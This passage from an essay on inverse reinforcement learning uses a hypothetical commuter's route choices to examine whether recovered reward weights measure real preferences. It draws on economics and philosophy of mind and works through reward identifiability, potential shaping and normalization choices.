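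Defenders of the preference reading can reasonably reply that the second analyst described the choice badly, because two lanes of one road are not separate options for the commuter. But this reply depends on knowing how the commuter sees the options, and the forecasting problem does not include that information.

### Changing the features

Suppose the analyst adds a second feature, "the trip is scenic", and the park turn is the only scenic option. Both features equal 1 for the park turn and 0 for the direct road, so the reward for a park trip is the sum of the two weights. The record determines only that sum:

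| Park weight | Scenic weight | Reward for a park trip | Forecast for the park turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 80% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 80% |
| 10 | −8.614 | 1.386 | 80% |

The three rows give identical forecasts every morning, but they describe different people if the weights are read as preferences. The first person likes parks and is indifferent to scenery, the second loves scenery and is indifferent to parks, and the third strongly loves parks and dislikes scenery almost as much.

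Grünwald and Dawid prove a limit on this freedom. Two sets of weights can give the same forecast only if the difference between them has no effect on how the possible outcomes compare. If some scenic trips avoided the park, the record could determine the two weights separately. In practice, features such as mileage and travel time often overlap heavily without coinciding. The record then determines the weights in principle, but only loosely, and a few unusual trips can change them a lot while barely changing the forecasts.

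The theory of how fast these methods learn reflects the same fact. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds both the distance between the forecast distribution and the true one and the error in the weights. It measures the weight error in the Hessian norm, which scales each error by how sharply the fitting loss curves in that direction. Moving from the first row of the table to the third changes the weights by (8.614, −8.614). The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian norm of the change is zero. The weights can therefore satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong about how much the commuter likes parks and scenery separately.

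Adding a feature can also reduce an existing weight to zero. Suppose the analyst starts recording the app's recommendations and finds that the fourth commuter follows them on 99 mornings in 100, whichever road the app recommends. The feature "follows the recommendation" then gets a weight of ln 99, about 4.60, and the park weight drops from 1.386 to zero. Someone who reads weights as preferences would say the analyst has corrected a mistake. But the first forecast was minimax-optimal given the facts known at the time, so its guarantee did not reveal the mistake.

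### Changing the loss

Log loss is only one way of scoring a forecast. Suppose the same commuter takes the stairs at work instead of the elevator on 95% of mornings. If the stairs have their own feature, log loss gives them a weight of ln 19, about 2.944, which is 2.12 times the park weight. Read as values, the weights would mean that the commuter cares about twice as much about the stairs as about the park.

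A forecaster might instead use quadratic loss, also called the Brier score. For each option, this forecaster takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the commuter chose the option, 0 if not), squares it, and adds up the results. The corresponding entropy is 1 − Σp², which equals 2p(1 − p) for two options. Its slope is 2 − 4p, so the weight is 4p − 2. A third forecaster might name the more likely option and lose one point for each wrong guess, a rule called zero-one loss. The corresponding entropy is 1 minus the larger probability.

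| Loss | Weight for an 80% choice | Weight for a 95% choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.386 | 2.944 | 2.12 |
| Quadratic | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Zero-one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three forecasters have the same record, and the first two make the same forecasts of 80% and 95%. Each weight in the table equals the extra penalty the forecaster receives when the commuter does the less usual thing. With log loss, for example, the penalty is 1.61 on a direct-road morning and 0.22 on a park morning, so the weight is 1.39.

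The entropies follow the definition that Grünwald and Dawid use to extend the worst-case guarantee beyond log loss. A distribution's generalized entropy is the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the distribution. Log loss suits purposes such as compressing data or betting a fixed share of one's wealth, but other purposes call for other losses. On the predictive reading, the ratio between the stairs and the park therefore depends partly on what the forecaster plans to do with the forecast.

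IRL researchers have built working methods on these alternatives. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replaced causal entropy with a version of the quadratic entropy and proved that the resulting policy minimizes the worst-case Brier score over sequences of actions. Their definition includes a factor of one half, which would change the quadratic weights above to 0.6 and 0.9 but leave their ratio at 1.5. They wanted a model that could give some actions zero probability, because when there are many actions the expert never takes, a softmax policy spreads noticeable probability over them. In simulations, their method earned higher average rewards than existing imitation methods.

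Mai and colleagues kept the logarithm but used a generalized entropy that can multiply the log loss by a different factor in each state. With a factor of 1 at the fork and 2 at the stairs, the commuter's weights would be 1.386 and 5.889, but the forecasts would still be 80% and 95%. They estimate the factors and the reward together from data, to capture how overlapping routes affect drivers' choices. Data can help determine the factors when several states share the same weights, but not when two unrelated choices have one weight each.

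In an economist's random utility model, the formula that links weights to choices depends on how the chooser's hidden reasons vary. For a choice between two options, log loss corresponds to the Gumbel shocks of the standard model, and quadratic loss corresponds to hidden reasons whose difference is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. If the analyst knew which distribution was right for the commuter, one ratio would be correct and the others wrong. But the forecaster chose log loss because of how forecasts are scored, which gives no information about the commuter's hidden reasons.

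### What the 2010 paper tested

The paper that introduced the method contains both readings. Ziebart and colleagues advise treating utilities as potentials when they contrast their model with a traditional influence diagram, a chart of a decision problem that an analyst uses to find the decisions with the highest expected utility. Elsewhere they write of "recovering the agents' utilities" and suggest that such models could help uncover the motives of negotiating parties.

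The group's other writing also mixes the language of prediction with the language of preference. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) reduces the modeling of behavior to recovering a utility function that explains it. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), presents the problem as predicting behavior from few examples, but calls one application "route preference modeling".

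The experiments in the 2010 paper are more informative than its vocabulary. All three used simulated demonstrators, so the experimenters knew the true utilities or costs.

In the three-agent chase, Ziebart and colleagues randomly chose each agent's probability of succeeding at an attempted move, between 0.2 and 1, and its utility for sharing a square with each of the others, between −1 and 1. For each of six settings, the model learned from five runs of 40 steps and then predicted a sixth. They scored the predictions by perplexity, a measure based on log loss, but did not score how close the recovered utilities were to the ones they had chosen.

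The vehicle experiment also tested how well the model predicted the simulated mechanic's actions. The experimenters fixed the mechanic's feature weights, computed each action's long-run value, added normally distributed noise, and had the mechanic take the action with the highest total. The model's error rate quickly fell to the limit set by the randomness in the data. The softmax formula corresponds to Gumbel noise, not normal noise, so the model predicted well even though one assumption behind the preference reading was false. Good prediction alone therefore cannot confirm that assumption.

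The helicopter experiment came closest to testing the recovered reward itself. Ziebart and colleagues took a controller designed to hover optimally in a simulator, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps. They fitted a cost function to these flights, computed the best controller for the fitted cost, and judged that controller by the true cost. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, did poorly because no cost function makes flights like these optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better.

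This result counts against the narrowest version of the predictive reading, because the fitted cost function did more than forecast the demonstrator. It captured enough of what the demonstrator was aiming at to produce better flying. But the score measured the controller's performance, not the accuracy of the cost function. Doubling the true cost function would lead to the same best controller and the same score. The demonstrator also had a cost function by design, so the experiment couldn't show whether real demonstrators have one.

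### Multipliers that measure something

A Lagrange multiplier can also measure something real. Transport planners have argued over whether the multipliers do so in their maximum-entropy forecasts of how people travel. Critics complained that the parameters "adjust only to the constraints imposed by the modeler". Donoso and de Grange (2010), in *A Microeconomic Interpretation of the Maximum Entropy Estimator of Multinomial Logit Models*, replied that the multipliers are also the maximum-likelihood estimates of utility in a random utility model. They showed that solving for the multipliers brings the utility of each person's chosen option as close as possible to the maximum expected utility of the options available.

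For the commuter, the gap Donoso and de Grange describe is V − θ·f̃, which is 1.61 − 1.11 = 0.50 per morning. This is the same expression as the forecaster's loss in the equal-loss proof. They therefore show that someone who already accepts the random utility model can read the multipliers as utilities. Their algebra also holds for the commuter with the die, so it gives no reason to accept the model.

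A stronger example comes from statistical mechanics, where Jaynes developed the maximum entropy principle. There, the multiplier on average energy is the inverse temperature, 1/kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If each atom in a gas has two possible energy states and four atoms in five are in the lower one, the energy gap divided by kT is ln 4, the same number as the commuter's weight. Physicists still treat temperature as more than a parameter in a forecast.

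Physicists have evidence for temperature that doesn't come from maximizing entropy. Thermometers based on mercury columns, electrical resistors and gas pressure work in different ways but agree. Two bodies in contact exchange heat until their temperatures are equal, so measuring one helps predict what will happen to the other. Energy is also special because it is conserved, whereas "the trip passes through the park" is a feature that an analyst found convenient. The exponential formula has also passed tests it could easily have failed, since it predicts the population of each of an atom's many energy states from a single temperature.

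Even in physics, the evidence is sometimes missing. Astronomers calculate an "excitation temperature" from the relative numbers of atoms or molecules in two energy states. In thin interstellar gas, it can differ from the temperature that describes how fast the particles move, and another pair of states may give a different value. The formula still gives a value, but astronomers treat it as a summary of those two populations and don't expect it to match a thermometer reading.

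To read 1.386 as a measurement of preference, an analyst would need several separate measures of the commuter's preference that agree. For example, the commuter might say in conversation that the park is worth a few extra minutes, accept a detour of about that length to reach it, and favor green routes to a similar degree on weekend trips. The analyst would also need to test the exponential formula on several options whose values had been measured in some other way. The commuter's record contains only two roads and one rate, and the log and quadratic formulas both fit it perfectly.

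## The view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice

The comparison with temperature depends on the assumption that a preference is something apart from the choices, which several kinds of evidence could help to measure. Many economists reject that assumption. In their view, "the commuter prefers the park" only describes how the commuter chooses, much as "Bergen is rainy" describes the weather there without naming a cause. An analyst who can correctly forecast the pattern of the commuter's choices would then, by definition, know what the commuter prefers.

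### Samuelson's program

The view goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained what consumers bought by supposing that they ranked bundles of goods and took the best bundle they could afford, but nobody could observe the rankings. Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases and work without the rankings, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala, *Preferences*, 2019). He assumed only that someone who selects one bundle over another does not also select the second over the first, a restriction now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

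*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how a program that was meant to eliminate utility became a way of producing utility functions. In 1950 Houthakker showed that, with a further restriction on choices, Samuelson's theory had the same implications for demand as the theory of rankings. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now use utility functions to forecast choices they have not observed, and IRL does much the same with reward functions.

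Beck distinguishes this program from two claims that often accompany it. The first is that economists should consider only people's choices as evidence. The second is that preferences, in economics, are nothing more than patterns in choice. Only the second claim would close the gap between forecasting people's choices and knowing their preferences. It applies only to the economist's technical term, so an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine may still be reporting a state of mind. Historians disagree about whether Samuelson held the second claim.

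The commuter breaks the weak axiom by choosing the park over the direct road on Monday and the direct road over the park on Friday. A choice-pattern theorist can respond by treating the pattern as statistical. "Prefers the park" then means "takes it more than half the time when both roads are open", and the weight of 1.386 is another way of writing the odds of four to one. Alternatively, the theorist can describe the options more finely. If the commuter has an errand on Fridays, "the direct road on a day with an errand" was not an option on Monday, so the choices are consistent.

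### Leaving out the causes of choice

Recent defenders of the view rely on describing options in more detail. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because tea is easier on the nerves before an important meeting. No consistent ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both mornings. A ranking that fits must cover options such as "coffee on a day with no important meeting, when I am not running late". Thoma argues that people seldom have attitudes toward anything so specific, since someone half asleep in the kitchen just thinks of coffee. Such a person can still choose consistently, so Thoma concludes that the preferences in an economist's model are better understood as descriptions of choices than as states of mind.

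Treating preferences as patterns lets an economist ignore what causes a choice, which Thoma calls black-boxing the causes of choice. The same models can then cover people who choose by habit, on impulse or after long thought, and economists have also applied them to rats and pigeons. The four commuters each take the park turn 80% of the time, but for different reasons: a liking for parks, a die, a Friday errand and an app. On the statistical version of the view, all four prefer the park to the same degree.

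That verdict is weaker than it seems, because Thoma does not deny that people have desires. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends fitting the choices first and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern. An analyst who did this could know all of the commuter's preferences, in the technical sense, without yet knowing whether the commuter likes parks.

One worry is that such preferences explain nothing, because if preferring the park consists in choosing it, "the commuter chose the park because the commuter preferred it" is circular. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), Vredenburgh replies that a good explanation can work by unifying many facts. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in a 1949 passage that Thoma quotes. He observed that a map of England explains the terrain even though cartographers draw it from nothing but the terrain.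 One weight fitted to one rate unifies very little, but the Pittsburgh taxi model is a better candidate for this kind of explanation. In *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024), Vredenburgh argues that behavioral preferences can also explain choices causally. They do this well, for example, when different inner processes could produce the same behavior, or when the environment is a significant cause of it.

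Christopher Clarke defends the view in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016), arguing that economists can treat preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the rest of positivism, the philosophy that distrusted talk of anything unobservable. *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* (2020), a later paper by Clarke, questions whether the rival view, functionalism, is different. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in linking a person's circumstances, other mental states and behavior. Clarke argues that their hypotheses reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, unless they restrict what counts as a cognitive variable in ways they would not welcome. "Something in the commuter plays the role of favoring the park" might then mean little more than "in these circumstances, the commuter turns off".

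### Patterns that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a related position. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a belief or desire is real if attributing it captures a real pattern in behavior, one that lets an observer predict what would otherwise look like noise. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list.

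The commuter's record meets that standard. A list of 100 mornings, with a 1 for the park and a 0 for the direct road, takes 100 bits. If the commuter took the park on 80 of them, 76 bits are enough, seven for the number of park mornings and 69 for which mornings they were. Log loss measures the same thing, since it is the length of an ideal code, so the minimax theorem has some bearing on Dennett's position. The theorem guarantees that there is a pattern to exploit, because a forecaster who knows only the 80% rate will average about 0.72 bits per morning, whatever else is true of the commuter, while one who gives both roads 50% needs a full bit.

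But a weighted coin that lands heads four times in five allows the same saving, and nobody thinks the coin wants heads. Attributing a desire is useful when it predicts more than a statistic does. If the commuter wants to be in the park, an observer can expect them to take a detour when the usual entrance is shut, or to walk there at lunchtime. The record of turns at one fork includes no such behavior, so "80% park" describes it as well as any desire would.

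The commuter with the Friday errand takes the direct road on Fridays and the park route on all other days, and this short rule predicts every morning without error. MCE IRL with a single park feature does not find the rule, and instead forecasts a weighted coin toss each morning. So even if the commuter's preference is nothing more than the pattern in their choices, the recovered policy may not describe that pattern.

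### What the commuter believes

Daniel Hausman, long the leading critic of revealed preference theory, argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) that preferences are rankings in a person's mind that take in everything the person finds relevant to a choice. The main argument against identifying preferences with choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. Guala illustrates this with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent makes the same choice because he prefers Bella Napoli.

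The commuter could be like Tony. Suppose the commuter would rather take the direct road but wrongly believes that roadworks close it four days a week. The analyst would see the same record and recover the same weight. Once someone corrects the mistake, the commuter stops going through the park, but still ranks the two roads the same way.

Thoma replies that economists should describe the options as the chooser sees them. A commuter who believes the direct road is closed sees only one available road, so taking it reveals no preference between the two. This proposal adds the person's beliefs to the model, but not their motives. A description of the options must be consistent with those beliefs and include any perceived feature that would affect the choice.

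This is difficult for an analyst with a log of turns, because the log contains no beliefs. Inferring them from behavior leads to what Guala calls a methodological circle, since an observer must know the preferences to infer beliefs from choices, and must know the beliefs to infer preferences. Beck adds that Thoma's proposal brings motives back under another name. The analyst should mention the roadworks when describing the options, but not the color of the road sign, because the commuter cares only about the roadworks. To tell which features to include, the analyst must already know something about the commuter's preferences.

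Thoma's test avoids the word "preference", since it depends only on whether the person would choose differently if the feature were absent. This position is consistent, but it requires the analyst to know about choices the commuter has not made before deciding how to describe the ones the commuter has made.

### Evidence and what it is evidence for

Even if choices were the only evidence about preferences, it would not follow that preferences are choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economics with archaeology. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists likewise treat the tracks electrons leave as evidence that electrons exist.

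Dietrich and List use this comparison to argue that if economics is a normal science, economists should treat preferences as real, at least provisionally. Scientists normally treat what their best theories posit as real unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories, and economists' best theories of decision-making contain relations that play the role of preferences. Dietrich and List regard preferences as mental states because motivating action is the kind of role that mental states play.

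Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen to show that the dispute has practical consequences. A dinner guest who takes large apples at home chooses the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small one. Good manners would explain these choices, and so would a wish for the host's approval or a complicated ranking of apples in social settings. A truthful guest could say which explanation is right, and the explanations may lead to different predictions about other occasions. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a fact about the guest's motives that the observed choices do not settle.

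Whether Dietrich and List's argument applies to the commuter depends on which theory the analyst accepts. They hold that accepting a theory commits us only to what appears in every admissible interpretation of it. Preferences meet this condition in the economists' random utility model, because it describes a chooser who ranks the roads each morning. They do not meet it in the forecasting problem behind MCE IRL, because an analyst can state and solve that problem for a commuter who tosses a coin. Realism about what good theories posit therefore supports attributing a preference for the park to this commuter only if there is already good evidence that the random utility model is true of them. The worst-case guarantee does not provide that evidence.

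### Whether choices can explain one another

Beck also denies that defenders of the choice-pattern view can explain choices as caused by preferences. Economists often say that a preference caused a choice, but if the preference is itself made up of choices, some choices would have to cause others. Beck tests this with a principle of expected utility theory, which says that someone who picks coffee over tea should also pick a lottery ticket for coffee over a similar ticket for tea. Suppose an experimenter changed only the first choice and left in place everything that normally produces the person's decisions. The person would still pick the ticket for coffee. The two choices go together because they have a common cause, and neither causes the other.

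Likewise, if a ringing phone makes the commuter miss the park turn at the fork one Monday, nobody expects this to weaken their tendency to take it on Tuesday, because whatever usually leads them through the park is still there.

A choice-pattern theorist can respond that circumstances cause choices, and that preferences summarize how they do so. Beck answers with another of Guala's examples. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighborhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would contribute if others did. Beck argues that it is hard to see why regret should be evidence about hypothetical choices unless it reveals something about what motivates Tony.

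This reasoning does not refute Vredenburgh's 2020 defense, since choices can be unified without causing one another. Beck does weaken the case for preferring the choice-pattern view, however, by pointing out that functionalists define a preference by its role, so they too can attribute one without knowing which inner process fills that role.

### One pattern, many rewards

Many reward functions can describe the same pattern of choice, so a theorist who thinks preferences are just such patterns needs to explain what "the recovered reward" refers to. Dietrich and List note that economists face a similar problem with utility. A person's choices among gambles determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, and most economists think it is meaningless to ask which of the equivalent functions is correct. The theorist can likewise use "the recovered reward" to mean the whole set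 of reward functions that fit the choices. On this view, whatever those functions have in common is a fact about the commuter, and their remaining differences are matters of notation.

When the park turn is the only scenic option, the record of the commuter's choices does not determine how to divide the reward for a park trip between the park and the scenery. A theorist who holds that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice must then accept that no division is correct, and so that there is no fact about whether the commuter likes scenery. Dennett accepted consequences of this sort. He held that two observers might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and predict equally well, and that there might be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

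Most people would expect there to be a fact about whether the commuter likes scenery. If the city opened a scenic road along the river, away from the park, a commuter who loved scenery would probably try it, and one who disliked scenery would not. The theorist can use this difference only by counting what the commuter would do on a road that does not exist yet as part of the pattern of choice.

### Choices the commuter has never faced

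An account of preference that leaves out unmade choices can get a person's preferences wrong. Beck returns to Thoma's coffee drinker and imagines an economist who observes this person only on days without important meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation, but it is wrong about the person, who will choose tea on the next day with an important meeting. Hausman raises a related problem for defining preferences by actual choices. Someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade may still prefer the toast.

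Thoma's own definition covers what a person "does or would choose", which avoids both problems. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice, and that the prediction relies on the person's current disposition to choose the toast if the occasion arises. Since the disposition depends on what the person would believe at the time, Hausman counts it as a mental state.

Guala agrees that preferences are dispositions but denies that they have to be mental. Salt is soluble even when dry, and people knew this long before chemists could explain it. A preference is likewise a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs, and it can have different causes. After a bad pepperoni pizza, Tony might turn down the next pepperoni pizza out of nausea, a later one after reflection and a third out of habit, but he has the same preference each time. A hiring committee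 that votes on candidates two at a time can also have preferences, even though they result from voting rules and aren't contained in any single mind.

A disposition of this kind must respond to circumstances. Tony usually eats at Pizza Vesuvio, but he would go elsewhere if it charged five dollars more. Guala contrasts this with a drug habit that would persist at any cost, which falls outside the theory of choice. On this account, to find out whether the commuter prefers the park, we have to ask what the commuter would do if the park road became slower or more expensive.

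Suppose the city is considering a toll on the park road, and the analyst adds the feature "dollars paid in tolls". Nobody has paid a toll yet, so the feature equals zero on every recorded morning, and any weight on it fits the record:

| Weight per dollar of toll | Forecast for the park turn, no toll | Forecast for the park turn, $2 toll | Worst-case loss per recorded morning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
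| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| −0.693 | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| −1.386 | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |

The rows describe a commuter who ignores the toll, one who becomes indifferent between the roads, and one who mostly switches to the direct road. On Guala's account, these different dispositions are different preferences. But all three reward functions yield the same minimax-optimal forecast for the recorded conditions, because the adversary in the theorem can vary the commuter's behavior only on mornings without a toll.

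Forecasting the commuter's choices under changed conditions requires further evidence, either from mornings with a toll or from knowledge of why the commuter turns off. Guala notes that economists can describe a disposition without knowing its causes, but that knowing them usually helps them describe it correctly. A commuter who likes the park might pay two dollars to drive through it. A commuter who follows an app will take whatever route it recommends once its makers have added the toll.

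## What survives when different rewards predict the same behavior

The record of the commuter's choices didn't determine the toll's weight because nobody had paid a toll. But even a record that covers every state and action can fail to determine the reward. With unlimited data, an analyst would know the commuter's policy exactly, but infinitely many reward functions would still produce that policy. Some statements about the commuter are true under all of these functions, while others are true only under the one the analyst happened to pick.

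### More unknowns than data

In a problem with |S| states and |A| actions in each, an unrestricted reward function consists of |S||A| numbers. A policy has just as many probabilities, but in each state they add up to 1, so only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are free. The reward therefore has |S| more unknowns than the policy has free probabilities, one for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use this count in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* to explain why behavior alone cannot determine a reward.

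Splitting each of the commuter's mornings into two steps makes the spare unknowns easier to see. At the fork, the commuter either turns or stays on, then drives along the park road or the direct road with nothing left to decide. This gives three states (the fork and the two roads) and four possible rewards, one each for turning, staying on, driving along the park road and driving along the direct road. The record supplies one free probability, the 80%, which leaves three unknowns, again one for each state.

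Here are two reward functions that fit, which differ in where they put the 1.386:

| | Park reward | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Making the turn | 0 | 1.386 |
| Staying on at the fork | 0 | 0 |
| Driving through the park | 1.386 | 0 |
| Driving along the direct road | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast for the turn | 80% | 80% |
| Forecast for the turn once it bypasses the park | 50% | 80% |

The park reward describes someone who enjoys being in the park. The turn reward describes someone who enjoys making the turn, perhaps because it avoids an awkward merge, and gets nothing from the park. Under both rewards, turning yields a total of 1.386 and staying on yields zero, so the softmax formula gives an 80% probability of turning.

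Now suppose the city reroutes the turn so that it bypasses the park and rejoins the direct road. The forecast drops to 50% with the park reward, because neither option leads to anything the commuter enjoys, but stays at 80% with the turn reward.

Any other split of the 1.386 between turning and the park also fits the old record, so the old record doesn't limit what the forecast after the rerouting can be. That forecast is 12% if turning is worth −2 and the park 3.386, and 95% if turning is worth 3 and the park −1.614.

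### Potential shaping

All of these rewards are related by potential shaping. Attach any number h(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[ h(s′) | s, a ] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and β is the discount factor, the number that multiplies later rewards, which is 1 for the commuter. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. The park reward becomes the turn reward if h is 1.386 on the park road and zero everywhere else. The reward for making the turn then rises by 1.386, because the turn leads to the park road, and the reward for driving through the park falls by the same amount.

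Kang gives a short proof that shaping leaves a softmax policy unchanged. Guess that the new action values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s). Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state lowers the log-sum-exp by that number, so V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). Putting this into the recursion gives

r′(s, a) + β E[ V′(s′) ] = r(s, a) + β E[ h(s′) ] − h(s) + β E[ V(s′) − h(s′) ] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

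which confirms the guess. (In a problem with a last step, h has to be zero after it.) A softmax policy depends only on how the action values in a state compare with each other, and these comparisons have not changed.

The converse holds as well. A softmax policy satisfies ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and therefore

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − β E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

Two rewards with the same policy share the first term on the right, so they can differ only in the terms that involve V, and that difference has the form of a shaping term. The economists Magnac and Thesmar established this for discrete choice models in 2002. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can serve as V. Choosing one of the fitting rewards therefore means deciding how good it is to be in each state, and the policy contains no information about that.

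The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which gives r = ln π. This is the log-policy reward, the negative of the forecaster's log loss. Shaping with h = V turns any reward that fits the behavior into this one. In the two-step morning, it assigns zero to both roads, so anyone who read it as a preference would conclude that the commuter doesn't care what happens after the fork.

Practical methods can recover this reward. In adversarial IRL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from a model's, while the model learns to make its moves harder to distinguish. Kang shows that if this training succeeds completely, the score inside the classifier equals ln π, which an analyst could have estimated by counting choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that min-max IRL restricted to log-policy rewards is equivalent to fitting a policy by maximum likelihood,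 with no reward function.

The park reward and the turn reward stopped being equivalent after the rerouting because the shaping term includes the average potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 description of potential shaping let rewards depend on the state the agent arrives in. With rewards defined that way, a bonus of 1.386 for entering the park from the fork would disappear once the turn stopped leading there, and the forecast would be 50%, as with the park reward. On every recorded morning, that bonus coincides with a bonus for making the turn. An analyst who records it as a reward for the action treats an effect of the old road layout as one of the commuter's tastes.

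### Noise, patience and places nobody goes

Temperature is another source of ambiguity, besides shaping. The general softmax formula divides every action value by a temperature τ, which measures how noisy the choices are. In the economists' account, τ is the scale of the hidden reasons. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects behavior, so a commuter with a park reward of 13.86 and a temperature of 10 would also turn on 80% of mornings. Researchers usually set τ to 1 and read all rewards in those units, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

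This matters when an analyst compares people. Suppose a neighbor takes the park turn on 60% of mornings, which gives a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. The commuter seems to like the park more than three times as much as the neighbor does. But if the neighbor's hidden reasons vary five times as widely as the commuter's, perhaps because the neighbor has small children, the neighbor's weight is 2.03 in the commuter's units, which is higher than the commuter's own.

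The discount factor β adds another unknown. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites results by Rust and by Magnac and Thesmar showing that choice probabilities alone cannot separate β from current payoffs. The park comes one step after the turn, so if β were 0.5, the reward for driving through the park would have to be 2.77 to produce the same 80%. People don't discount the next ten minutes that steeply, but in decisions about schooling or savings the later rewards are years away, and a patient person who mildly likes them can act just like an impatient person who likes them a lot.

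Finally, no behavior reveals the reward of a place the demonstrator cannot reach. Suppose a locked gate on the park road leads to a lakeside drive. The drive could be worth 10 to the commuter or −10, and either number fits the observed behavior, since neither affects the value of any state on the way to work. If the city unlocks the gate, the forecast is that the commuter will go through it almost every morning if the reward is 10 and almost never if it is −10. A softmax demonstrator eventually tries every available action, so with unlimited data only unreachable places lack evidence about their rewards. A real record also contains little evidence about many places that the demonstrator could reach but rarely does.

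### What makes the reward unique, and what it costs

Researchers have many ways to pick one reward from the set that fits, but Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no consensus on how to choose. They study rewards that may change over time, and propose taking the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features. Such rules make a reward easier to interpret, and in their grid-world tests the chosen rewards also carried over better to new situations. But choosing the reward with the fewest features can't decide between the park reward and the turn reward, because each needs only one.

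Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action. Kang works through the proof that this is enough. If a₀ is the anchor in state s, the formula for r rearranges to

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + β E[ V(s′) | s, a₀ ] − ln π(a₀ | s)

The analyst knows everything in this equation except V. Solving it gives the value of every state, and the earlier formula then gives the reward of every action.

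At the fork, staying on is a natural anchor with a reward of zero. But the method needs an anchor in every state, and each of the two roads has only one action, so the analyst has to supply the reward for driving along each road. The usual convention is to set both to zero, and the calculation then returns the turn reward. To get the park reward, the analyst would have to enter 1.386 for driving through the park, which is the number they set out to find.

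Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", since every policy remains possible under it. That is correct as long as the dynamics stay the same. But for the rerouted turn, the choice of anchor determines whether the forecast is 50% or 80%, so that choice needs supporting evidence.

Analysts can sometimes use evidence other than the observed choices to set or check the rewards they assume. Models of when firms enter and leave a market often set a firm's scrap value to zero. In 2014, Kalouptsidi checked this kind of assumption for shipping, using the prices of new ships and of ships sold for demolition, and found that scrap values varied dramatically with market conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the anchor to a known average reward in each state. In medicine, an analyst might take that average from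 historical records of how patients fared under standard care.

A different approach assumes that rewards depend only on states. This excludes the turn reward, because a commuter who cares only about where they are can't enjoy the turn for its own sake. The park road is then worth 1.386 more than the direct road, and the forecast after the rerouting is 50%. Both figures depend on this assumption about what the commuter can care about.

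Part of that assumption is testable. Suppose two lanes at the fork both lead onto the park road. A reward that depends only on states implies that the commuter uses both lanes equally often, so no such reward fits a commuter who takes the left lane nine times in ten. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for such a reward to exist.

Even when a reward on states fits, it may not be unique. Shehab and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves from A to B and may either like B or dislike A. Likewise, the commuter's park road could be worth 1.386 and the direct road zero, or the park road zero and the direct road −1.386. Cao and colleagues trace this kind of ambiguity to how the states connect. The commuter passes the fork once and takes one road every morning, so raising the fork's reward and lowering both roads' rewards by the same amount never affects the choice.

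The third remedy is to observe behavior in more than one setting. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with different dynamics or discount factors either determine a shared reward up to an added constant or show that no single reward fits both. This requires the settings to differ enough that no nontrivial shaping term leaves both policies unchanged. One person observed before and after such a change in setting can stand in for the two agents.

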